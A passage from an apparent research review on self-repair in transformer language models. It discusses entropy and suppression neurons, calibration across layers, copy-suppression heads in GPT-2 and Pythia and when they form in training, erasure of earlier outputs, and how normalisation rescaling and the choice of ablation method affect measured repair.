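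| Neuron's output after ablation | Length of stream | Correct token's logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (no response) | 5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 3.33 | 0.93 |

In the last row, the logit ends up higher than before the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda saw on some tokens. The example leaves out the rescaling caused by removing the head's own output. Rushing and Nanda divide self-repair among later heads, MLP layers and the final normalisation. They count an entropy neuron's contribution as normalisation, even though it comes from a neuron's response.

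Stolfo and colleagues found that an entropy neuron does respond when an earlier head stops working. They gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row. During the repeat, induction heads made the model very confident, and one entropy neuron became much more active. Limiting that neuron to its average activation from the first pass cut the entropy by up to 70%. On text that repeats naturally, the reduction was at most 20%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents much larger losses when it is confidently wrong, similar to the subtraction in the two-token example.

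Switching off the strongest induction head, by making it attend only to the first token, reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Switching off randomly chosen heads in nearby layers had little effect. The calibration account requires this kind of response, although the experiment did not measure how much of the lost logit the drop in activation restored.

Much of the neuron's response seems to depend on a general sign that the text is repeating, which usually accompanies high confidence, rather than on confidence itself. Replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text lowered the neuron's activation only to about 8. That average contains no information about which token comes next, but it does indicate repetition. An ablation that preserved the sign of repetition while lowering confidence should therefore produce little repair through this neuron.

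Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, disabled the mechanism altogether by replacing the variable scale in every normalisation layer of GPT-2 Medium with a constant while fine-tuning the model. Ablating its three main entropy neurons then had no effect on the loss. The model also became overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. But fine-tuning without removing normalisation also weakened these neurons, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes contributed to the overconfidence.

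Stolfo and colleagues also identified token-frequency neurons, which shift the model's prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Those frequencies are a sensible fallback when the context gives little information. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. If an ablation made this neuron less active, the correct token's logit would recover if the token was common and fall further if it was rare. On repeated text, however, the neuron made the model more confident, since returning it to its earlier average raised the entropy.

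### Calibration from layer to layer

If late components correct overconfidence, predictions read from the middle of a network should be more overconfident than the final ones. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tested this in *Calibration Across Layers* with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They applied the logit lens after each layer and measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions with similar confidence.

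In Phi-2, accuracy levelled off by about layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last three layers while accuracy barely changed. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B showed similar trends. Joshi and colleagues averaged the changes that Phi-2's last three layers make to the residual stream. Adding a small amount of this average direction improved calibration without reducing accuracy, but the direction did not work in the other models.

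Some of the overconfidence in earlier layers may come from a mismatch between those layers and the final matrix that the logit lens applies to them. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studied recursive language models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. For each depth, it calculated the temperature, which is the number the logits must be divided by for the best calibration. A temperature above 1 means the model is overconfident. The temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every reduced depth and about 1 at full depth. In models trained at varying depths, it stayed near 1 at every depth.

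Such a mismatch would explain why middle layers look overconfident even if no later component corrects anything. It explains less well why Phi-2's calibration error rises and then falls over several layers. The tuned lens would be a fairer test.

The last layers do not always improve calibration. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that calibration in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was best in the late-intermediate layers, well before the output. This model had received further training to follow instructions, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that such training systematically damages calibration. The result is therefore weak evidence of what next-token training produces on its own.

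### Calibration during training

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that all the base models it tested were well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning in text. It attributes this to developers stopping training before the loss on text held out from training starts to rise. As a result, no simple adjustment to the model's confidence would lower the loss much further. Developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy after the loss has begun to rise, which can leave the classifiers badly overconfident.

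This supports the claim that next-token training penalises overconfidence, but a model can be well calibrated without any component that responds to confidence.

However, calibration does not necessarily improve steadily during training. *Phases of Uncertainty* (Durai, 2025) followed GPT-2 models from several random starting points and found that their predictions were cautious and fairly well calibrated at first. Later in training, their confidence rose while their calibration worsened, especially on text unlike the training data. If confidence-regulating neurons cause self-repair, repair should increase as these neurons develop, which may not be when overall calibration is best.

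There is little evidence about when that happens. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that neurons shared between independently trained models appear early and become more common as training continues, particularly in deeper layers, but this finding covers many kinds of neurons. Entropy neurons seem to form before fine-tuning, because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same ones in base models and their fine-tuned versions. It concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between the two.

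Dropout may encourage entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues compared two otherwise identical versions of Pythia-160M, trained with and without dropout on the residual stream. With dropout, the final matrix responded even more weakly to the directions that affect its output least, which are the ones entropy neurons use. The comparison did not measure self-repair, but dropout could strengthen this form of it without being necessary for it, since the standard Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, also have entropy neurons.

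### Which repairs calibration can explain

The calibration account predicts more repair where earlier components make the model overconfident, but not where high confidence is justified. In the two-token example, a token that is right 99.9% of the time should have a logit of 6.9, and subtracting from it would raise the loss. Rushing and Nanda selected tokens by the size of a head's direct effect, so their results do not test this prediction. Researchers could test it by grouping similar contexts, measuring how overconfident the model would be in each group without its suppression and entropy neurons, and checking whether the more overconfident groups show more repair. Ablating a head while holding those neurons at their activations from the intact model would show how much of the repair they supply.

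The account also predicts that later components repair logits rather than intermediate features, such as a record of the previous token. Calibration depends only on the final probabilities, so pressure to improve it would not specifically favor rebuilding a missing feature. Rushing and Nanda's impression that previous-token heads are not repaired fits this prediction, but their measure would not detect such repair if it occurred. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers replace lost features as well as lost logits.

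The Hydra effect is harder to explain this way, because a later attention layer adds more to the right answer instead of subtracting less. The same loss could train a head to add less when the prediction is already strong enough, and such a head would add more after an ablation. But the confidence-regulating neurons found so far are in MLP layers, so they explain the late MLP layers' share of the repair better than the attention layer's.

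Even where entropy neurons produce repair, their effect on calibration does not show that they formed because of that effect. They keep large weights despite weight decay, which suggests that they lower the training loss, but they could do this in more than one way. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studies their role when a prompt contradicts what the model has memorised. Gurnee and colleagues found cases where raising an entropy neuron's activation made the model more confident, and caution that their interventions do not establish a general mechanism for handling uncertainty.

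A suppression neuron might begin by correcting one specific mistake, such as predicting a year after every "in", and improve calibration only as a side effect. Checkpoints saved during training could help show whether overconfidence caused the suppression instead. If it did, the model should first become overconfident in a particular context, then develop suppression and self-repair together in that context.

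## Copy suppression and the order in which copying and suppressing heads form

Researchers have only a rough idea of what most suppressing components are for. The exception is an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of words the model is about to repeat. Because researchers know what mistake this head corrects, they can look through a model's checkpoints to see whether the mistake came before the correction.

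### How one head suppresses copying

The head is L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero. In the text "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" again, because many words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. L10H7 attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers that word's logit. This leaves more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war".

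*Copy Suppression* checked both steps in the head's weights. To test the attention step, the researchers gave the head an input representing a prediction of a single token and compared how strongly it would attend to every token in the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, it attended most to the predicted token. To test the output step, they calculated what the head writes when it attends to a given token. For 85% of tokens, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The head also suppresses close relatives of a word, so an earlier "prisons" can lower the logit of "prison".

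The researchers then measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text comes from copy suppression by deleting everything else it does. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered those tokens' logits. They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, and did the same after ablating the head's whole direct effect:

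$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

The reduced head therefore left about 23% of the divergence that a full ablation causes. By other measures, copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% of the size of the change at each token, whether it helped or harmed. L10H7 makes predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it improves, so it helps only on average.

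### Suppression that stops when copying stops

In the sentences about Mary and John, L10H7 makes the prediction worse. Three heads copy "Mary", the correct answer, to the output. L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer, L11H10, lower the logit for "Mary", but not enough to change the model's first choice.

Ablating the three copying heads weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two suppressing heads subtract less from it. *Copy Suppression* measured every later head's direct effect on the margin between the two names before and after this ablation, and found that the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. Their share comes from weaker suppression, since neither head ever adds support for "Mary".

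In another test, the researchers replaced only the input that the suppressing heads receive from the copying heads, using output from sentences with other names. Both suppressing heads then attended almost equally to the two names, so their preference for suppressing "Mary" on this task seems to come entirely from the copying heads.

Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. L10H7 weakens a prediction before L11H10 reads it, so L11H10 suppresses it less. Ablating L10H7 leaves the prediction at full strength, so L11H10 suppresses it more. This is active compensation, but L11H10 uses the same mechanism on every text.

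Backup heads respond to the copying heads in the opposite way:

| | While the copying heads predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After ablation of the copying heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing heads | Attend to it more | Lower its logit | Attend to it less and lower its logit less |
| Backup heads | Attend to it less | Raise its logit | Attend to it more and raise its logit more |

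The researchers could not identify the signal that keeps the backup heads from attending to "Mary" in the intact model. They tested the direction that raises the "Mary" logit, because the copying heads write strongly in it. Removing that direction from the later heads' input made little difference to most backup heads, so those heads must respond to something else the copying heads write.

Even L10H7 depends only partly on the directions of predicted tokens. Recalculating its attention from those directions alone reproduced 25% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Allowing for related words and adjusting the strength of attention to each token raised this to 61%.

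### Three theories of why suppressing heads form

*Copy Suppression* offers three speculative theories of why training produces such heads and suggests how checkpoints could test them.

The first explanation for suppressing heads is that they reduce overconfidence. Most heads in GPT-2 Small make the model's predictions more concentrated, but L10H7 spreads them out more than any other head. L10H7 also lowers a measure of overconfidence based on how far the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, while most other heads raise it.

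The paper also states that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This is probably reversed, because the paper's own entropy measurements and the head's mechanism both indicate that L10H7 lowers confidence, so removing its effect should make the model more overconfident.

In either case, better calibration may be only a side effect, as it may be for suppression neurons. The proposed test is to find the texts on which the head reduces the loss most while it is forming. If overconfidence drove its formation, the model should have been giving the wrong token a very high probability on those texts.

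According to the second theory, early heads learn to copy words indiscriminately because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. Suppressing heads then form to correct this copying where it is wrong, as in "love and love". Seeing "of" once doesn't make another "of" more likely, so heads wouldn't learn to copy it, and L10H7 mostly doesn't suppress such words. But the final matrix in GPT-2 Small also has shorter vectors for function words, which might make predictions of them less confident, so the other two theories predict the same exception. A better test would be whether suppressing heads form when copying appears in other heads.

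The third theory concerns tied embeddings, which bias a model towards repeating the current token. It predicts that a suppressing head will attend mainly to that token early in training.

These theories can all be partly true, and a head may end up with functions that had nothing to do with why it formed. For instance, L10H7 might have begun by suppressing exact repeats and only later extended this to related words.

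Results from a much smaller model complicate the first two theories. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were close together, both heads first learned to copy numbers. One head then copied a shrinking range of numbers until it switched to suppressing the numbers the other head copied.

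Copying came first here too, but ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged, slightly raised the loss and made the predictions less confident, so the head had been increasing confidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppressing heads calibrate copying by lowering confidence when accuracy is low and raising it when accuracy is high. They also think weight decay contributed by shrinking the second head, which this simple task hardly needed, until it could make only small adjustments.

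The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output and correct it case by case. This kind of copy suppression therefore can't produce self-repair.

### Copying before suppression in Pythia

In an early study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined training checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name-copying heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, and copy-suppressing heads appeared over the same period, though at varying speeds. The study did not establish which type forms first.

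In Pythia, the suppressing heads help with the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier components predict both names, and the suppressing heads lower the prediction of "John", which appears more often.

Tigges and colleagues also found that individual heads can lose their function during training. One head in Pythia-160M was copying names by about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model's performance on the task remained stable. They think self-repair may have helped keep it stable but did not test this. The "natural dropout" conjecture requires such losses, although other heads may have taken over the task before this one stopped.

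In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined the order more closely in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They tested whether each checkpoint gave "Mary" or "John" the higher logit, so random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy began near 50%, fell to about 30% early in training and later rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy also fell below 50% in nine more 160-million-parameter models that differed in random seed, data order or starting weights.

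Accuracy fell even though the models were not getting worse at predicting text in general. In Pythia-160M, accuracy was lowest at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens, while the loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The models also had little confidence in the repeated name, such as "John". At the low point, Pythia-160M gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and on almost every prompt its first choice was some other token.

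To find the cause, the researchers used one set of prompts to select heads that seemed to favour the wrong name. On other prompts, they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from sentences where no name repeats. This shifted the margin towards the correct name by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in Pythia-410M and 0.38 in Pythia-1B.

The researchers tested whether the heads were copying a particular name or only responding to repetition. They replaced what the heads read at the first mention of "John" with what they would have read from another name there. In Pythia-160M, the logit of the original name fell by about 2.0 and that of the substituted name rose by about 2.3, so the heads were copying the name they read.

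Dahiya and Blondin then picked the head that did most to support the correct answer at the end of training and traced it back through the checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, this head placed less than 1% of its attention on the second "John" at step 2,000 and had almost no direct effect on that name. By step 3,000, as accuracy recovered, it placed 85% of its attention there and clearly lowered the logit of "John". Its suppression was several times stronger by the end of training.

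In a separately trained Pythia-160M with more frequent checkpoints, the group of copying heads became reliably harmful at step 1,800, and the group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful at step 6,000.

### Moving the finished head back in time

The head's late development could coincide with the recovery without causing it. To test its effect, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the same head of the model at its low point and left every other weight unchanged:

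| Model | Lowest accuracy | Margin at that point | Margin with the final head's weights | Margin at the end of training | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32% | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 29% | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | 36% | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% |

In each model, this one head was enough to reverse the average preference. Copying the final weights of eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 11% of the improvement. Multiplying the undeveloped head's output by 16 left accuracy well below 50% in the two models where the researchers tried it, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just strengthen the one it had.

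Suppression was one of several changes. In Pythia-410M, also adding the final weights of the eight heads that most strongly support the correct name raised the recovery from 68% to 88%. The copying heads became much less harmful later in training, and some groups of them became useful.

The order may not be specific to Pythia. In two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, information about the repeated name was already harmful at step 1,500, while the heads that would later suppress it had almost no effect. The order also fits results from a factual task in which the prompt gives the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first capital again. Accuracy fell from 57% to 8% before rising to 92%, and the head that eventually suppressed the wrong capital was still inactive during the fall. But subject–verb agreement showed no comparable reversal, so the pattern is not a general rule about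 how models learn.

### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin also trained small models on an artificial task with a common rule and a rare exception. Each example has three symbols. Usually they are all different, and the answer is the last one. In the exceptions, the last symbol repeats the first, and the answer is the middle one. A model that has learned only to copy the last symbol gets every exception wrong. In all ten training runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance at some point.

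The gradient of the loss suggests why suppression would develop after copying. Suppose there are 50 symbols and 5% of the examples are exceptions. Before training, the model gives every symbol a probability of 2%. The downward push on a wrong symbol's logit equals that symbol's probability, so the push on the repeated symbol in an exception is only 0.02, while the upward push on the last symbol's logit in an ordinary example is 0.98.

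Once the model has learned to copy and gives the last symbol a probability of 95%, the downward push on that symbol in an exception is 0.95, almost 50 times stronger than at the start. A component that suppresses repeated symbols therefore has little effect on the loss until the model has started copying them. The model could learn to raise the middle symbol's probability from the beginning, but this would help in only one example in 20.

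How often the exceptions occur also seems to matter. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on Wikipedia text with some sequences replaced by sentences like the one about Mary and John. With 5% or 15% of the sequences replaced, accuracy on new names fell below 50% and then recovered to about 90% in the main runs. With 30% replaced, accuracy finished at only 76% but never fell below its starting level, so a model can learn the task without first getting worse at it.

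Two small models trained only on ordinary web text developed the same harmful sensitivity to repetition, but neither developed a strong preference for the correct name. These results show that the early sensitivity doesn't depend on artificial examples, but not how training on ordinary text corrects it.

Dahiya and Blondin do not establish why copying comes first in Pythia. The gradient calculation suggests that suppression may become useful only once copying has made the repeated name a strong candidate. Alternatively, the training data may set the order in some other way. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by delaying copying during training. If suppression depends on copying, suppression should also form later.

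### From correction to self-repair

The order in which the heads form in Pythia supports the second theory, that suppression corrects earlier, cruder copying. The narrow form of the first theory fits less well, because at the low point the repeated name's probability was far below the very high levels at which more confidence brings little benefit. But this is only a partial version of the proposed test, because the prompts were not chosen as the ones on which the new head helped most. The two theories also overlap, since a model that copies too readily is overconfident about copied words.

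If suppression began as a way to correct copying errors, it could produce self-repair as a side effect, without any training pressure to survive damage. Suppressing heads also weaken some correct predictions. When a researcher ablates the copying heads that made those predictions, the suppression stops, which offsets part of the loss. This would not explain backup heads, which respond to ablation by raising the correct token's logit themselves, not by suppressing it less.

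Dahiya and Blondin did not measure self-repair or test whether the suppressing heads in Pythia respond to the copying heads' output, as L10H7 does. In Pythia-160M, the main suppressing head's attention to the second "John" fell from 93% to 68% when the researchers replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output on a sentence without the repetition. The head may therefore respond partly to the repetition itself. If so, it would keep suppressing "John" after the copying heads were ablated, which would reduce or eliminate the repair.

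Researchers could use the same checkpoints to test whether suppression causes the repair. They could ablate the copying heads in Pythia-160M at step 2,000, at step 3,000 and at the end of training, and compare the fall in the repeated name's logit with the heads' direct effect. If suppression is the cause, there should be almost no repair at step 2,000 and more at each later checkpoint. Any repair at step 2,000 would need another explanation.

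## Side effects of removing one term from a balanced sum

Copy suppression corrects a known mistake, but some self-repair may arise without serving a corrective function. A logit is the sum of thousands of positive and negative contributions, and the training loss depends only on the total. If some contributions offset others, removing one can also remove part of what was offsetting it. The final normalisation also rescales the whole sum when a term is missing.

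Ahmad and colleagues come closest to stating the balancing view when they argue that later units always oppose an earlier signal and that ablation merely releases this opposition. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may be a by-product of some other mechanism. Neither group argues that rough balancing develops because training fixes only the total, so that claim is an inference from their results.

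### Many ways to reach the same total

Suppose that on four texts the correct token should have a logit of 2. An early component A always adds 1, a later component B responds to A differently on each text, and the rest of the model supplies whatever is missing:

| B's response to A | Rest of the model | Logit, intact | Logit, A ablated | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
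| −0.7 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| +0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The intact model's loss is the same in all four cases, so training does not favor a uniform response from B. Ablating A then produces the pattern researchers observe, in which repair is partial on average, varies from text to text, and sometimes more than makes up for A's removal.

A fixed total also means that where A contributes more than usual, the other contributions must add up to less. But this does not guarantee self-repair. In Rushing and Nanda's example of a component that writes 1 and a later one that writes −0.7, ablating the first costs only 0.3 if the second was responding to it. If both were responding to some earlier signal instead, the −0.7 stays in place and the ablation costs the full 1:

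| What the later component reads | Intact | First component ablated | Fall in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first component's output | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The same earlier signal as the first | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | −0.7 | 1 | 0 |

Rushing and Nanda count only the first arrangement as erasure. So balancing can explain why contributions offset each other, but self-repair also requires later components to read the outputs of earlier ones.

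Another problem is that weight decay would gradually remove the offset if a single component could replace the pair with no other effect. In the two-weight model of a component, the smallest penalty for a contribution is twice its size. A pair that writes 1 and −0.7 therefore has a minimum penalty of 3.4, compared with 0.6 for a single component that writes 0.3. The offset is more likely to persist if A and B are also useful on other texts, since training cannot adjust their weights for each text separately.

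### How much of a logit cancels

Real logits contain a lot of cancellation. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logits of 18 language models into contributions from single neurons and single channels of attention heads. The contributions that lowered the predicted token's logit totaled a median of seven times the net total. In a model with GPT-2 Small's design, they were about 20 times the net, so each unit of net support came from about 21 units of upward contributions minus 20 units of downward ones.

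Much of this could arise without coordination. That model has 46,080 such components, and if each contributed a random amount, the positive and negative contributions would largely cancel. Oskin finds that many components each make a small downward contribution, and attributes these contributions to maintaining the residual stream.

He also looked for components that suppress a particular rival token. He used pairs of contexts that ended in the same four tokens but led to different predictions. Removing the eight components that most strongly suppressed the rival made the model predict it in only 8–26% of pairs. Total suppression of the rival was no larger than for any other token. Most suppression therefore seems not to target particular tokens, although copy suppression shows that some does.

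Oskin also reports that about three quarters of a layer's output to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of its input. This could connect balancing to self-repair, because a layer that responds linearly to its whole input responds to every earlier component. Ablating a component therefore changes the layer's output even if no part of the layer specialises in that component. The change counts as repair wherever the layer's output partly cancels its input.

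When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of their combined contribution. He attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, but the measurement also includes the effect of normalisation.

Only some components show this offsetting. *AtP* (2024), which develops a fast way to estimate the effects of ablations, found that some important components were easy to miss because their direct and indirect effects mostly cancelled. For two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect. But among components with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77, so the total effect was typically larger.

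### Erasure neurons and the risk of selecting noise

A similar balance exists within a single layer. The last MLP layer of Pythia-160M nearly always raised the correct token's logit, but the neuron in it that compensated most for an ablated head was usually one that suppressed that token. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons could account for most of the layer's repair on a given token, but these neurons varied between prompts.

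In the four models Rushing and Nanda examined, roughly 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely changed. The other 40% changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the largest compensating changes could add up to more than the layer's total repair.

Choosing the top neurons separately for each token can make repair look more concentrated than it is. Suppose the contributions of 40% of a layer's 3,072 neurons change at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 logits. The ten largest increases would still add up to about 0.27 logits, and they would come from different neurons for each token. Neurons chosen this way would also tend to have had unusually low contributions before the ablation, so they would look like erasure neurons.

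Chance probably doesn't fully explain the compensation, because Rushing and Nanda observed informally that the same neurons often compensate throughout a prompt. A stricter test would select the neurons using one replacement for the head's output, then measure their response to a different replacement.

### Clearing space in the residual stream

If erasure is real, later components may clear information that the model wrote earlier and no longer needs in order to free space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that this space is scarce. In Oskin's GPT-2-sized model, 46,080 components share a stream of 768 dimensions, or 60 components per dimension.

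In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) tracked the output of one first-layer head in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, on 300 samples of training text. The output remained almost intact through the second layer. Then six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 91% of it.

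Janiak and colleagues tested whether the erasing heads were responding to the first head by subtracting that head's output from the information the third-layer heads could copy, while leaving it in the residual stream everywhere else. About 91% of the output then remained after the third layer, compared with 12% normally, so the erasure depended largely on the third-layer heads reading that output.

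The first head directly affected some logits, but not by doing useful computation. One prompt, about something in a cupboard being either on the top or on the bottom, stopped just before "bottom", which the model correctly predicted. The head appeared to raise the logit for "bottom" relative to "top", but the effect was just as large when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input. Its output simply happened to point partly towards "bottom".

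Across ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's direct effect on the margin between the model's top two predictions. Zeroing the first head should therefore produce substantial self-repair, even though that head contributed nothing meaningful to the choice of word. Resample ablation should produce much less, because the head's output on another text has nearly the same direct effect, leaving little loss to repair.

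This evidence comes from one head in one small model. The forum version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes a further step, in which later components reuse the cleared directions, but leaves it for future work. Without evidence of this reuse, freeing space is a plausible but unestablished reason for the erasure.

### How rescaling restores a logit

Normalisation can produce self-repair even when no later component responds. Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $w$ the direction for the correct token and $S$ the scale that the normalisation layer divides by, so that the logit is $r \cdot w / S$. Ablating a head in the last layer changes the stream by $\Delta$ and the scale to $S'$. If nothing else changes, the new logit is

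$$\text{logit}' = \frac{(r+\Delta)\cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE})$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta \cdot w / S$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the scale so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $15 \times 0.02 = +0.30$ and the second is $-0.5 \times 1.02 = -0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The remaining 0.29 of the direct effect counts as self-repair.

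A 2% change matters this much because it applies to the entire logit, and the head supplied only a small part of that. The amount of repair therefore depends heavily on the other components:

| Original logit | Direct effect lost | Change in the logit | Self-repair | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 15 | 0.2 | +0.10 | 0.30 | 148% |

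The same small change in scale can thus produce partial, noisy and excessive repair.

Ablation tends to shrink the scale because a head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 1, with a cosine of 0.2 between them. Zeroing the head shortens the stream to $\sqrt{97}$, or about 9.85, so the ratio of the original length to the new one is 1.015. Resampling the output as an unrelated vector of length 1 restores some of the length but not the alignment, so the stream's length is $\sqrt{98}$, or about 9.90, and the ratio is 1.010.

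Rushing and Nanda compared the methods on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. Among the tokens where the head mattered most, zero ablation shrank the scale on all of them, mean ablation on 98.75%, and resample ablation on about 91%. Zeroing another head in that layer shortened the residual stream by about 5%, enough to add nearly 0.8 to a logit of 15. But for one head in GPT-2 Small, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

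### How much of the repair comes from rescaling

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect across several models. For each token, they subtracted the changes in later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to normalisation. They then divided this remainder by the head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0% and 100%, because small direct effects otherwise produced extreme percentages.

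Capping can raise the average. If normalisation restored 40% of the loss on half the tokens and added another 40% to the loss on the rest, its average effect would be zero, but capping would turn the negative values into zeros and raise the average to 20%. Capping also lowers values above 100%, so the overall bias could be upward or downward. Rushing and Nanda therefore treat the 30% as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

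The paper also describes the figure in two ways, as 30% of the direct effect and as up to 30% of the self-repair. These are different quantities. If a model restores 60% of a head's direct effect and normalisation accounts for 30 of those percentage points, normalisation supplies half of the self-repair. The calculation the paper describes uses the direct effect.

Rescaling also restores less of the correct token's margin over its rivals than of its logit, because it scales up every token's logit. In the example with a logit of 15, suppose the closest rival has a logit of 12 and the ablated head did not affect it. Without rescaling, the margin would fall from 3 to 2.5. With rescaling, the two logits become 14.79 and 12.24, and the margin is 2.55. Rescaling therefore restores 58% of the lost logit but only 10% of the lost margin.

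Oskin recommends measuring the margin between logits because he describes normalisation as shifting all logits equally, which would cancel exactly. But normalisation multiplies the logits, so some of its effect remains, and the remainder grows with the margin. When Gupta and colleagues measured the margin between two names in GPT-2 XL, normalisation supplied about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits restored, which fits a modest role.

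### What an ablation puts in place of the signal

A transformer has no neutral value for a missing output, so every ablation must substitute something. Rushing and Nanda point out that no input may be able to produce the resulting combination of internal values. Training never shaped the model's response to such a state, so apparent compensation may be an artifact of the ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues show how the choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose that in their true-or-false task a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. The information about truth is in the distance from the midpoint, 2, and zero lies well outside the range:

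| Replacement | Signal on the true statement | Signal on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | Reversed, at twice the strength | Doubled |
| 2 (mean ablation) | Removed | Removed |
| 3 (resampled from a true statement) | Unchanged | Reversed |
| 1 (resampled from a false statement) | Reversed | Unchanged |

Suppose a later unit always writes −0.3 times the signal. On the true statement, it lowers the correct answer's score by 0.3 when the model is intact. After mean ablation it writes nothing, which looks like removed erasure. After zero ablation it writes +0.6 and seems to have taken over the neuron's function. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases. In practice the +0.6 response would probably be smaller, since Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off once the signal is more than fully reversed.

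The choice of ablation method matters less when the question is whether a prediction survives. When Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a prediction, zero, mean and resample ablation changed the model's top prediction at rates within seven percentage points of each other. Measuring the size of the repair takes more care, and Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed.

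### Repair that these side effects do not explain

Rescaling cannot account for the Hydra effect. Changing the final scale multiplies every component's contribution by the same factor, but the response that McGrath and colleagues saw among attention layers came from a single layer. Many small, accidental offsets would not produce such a concentrated response either.

Rescaling also cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one. Ahmad and colleagues found contributions that changed sign when they reversed and then amplified a signal in the intact model's verdict. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. In the three units they checked in detail, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. They caution that the 4.5% limit does not apply to ordinary ablations, which shrink the stream more than their intervention does.

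The strongest argument against accidental balancing is that erasure often depends on its target, and the weights must encode this dependence. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which each signal neuron writes with the directions that later units read. In each of their four models, the unit that opposed the signal most strongly was aligned with it 4.7 to 34 standard deviations above the average for random readers in the same layer. Chance overlap would not produce such values, so training must have shaped these connections. The adjacent-layer cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues found also operates in ordinary use.

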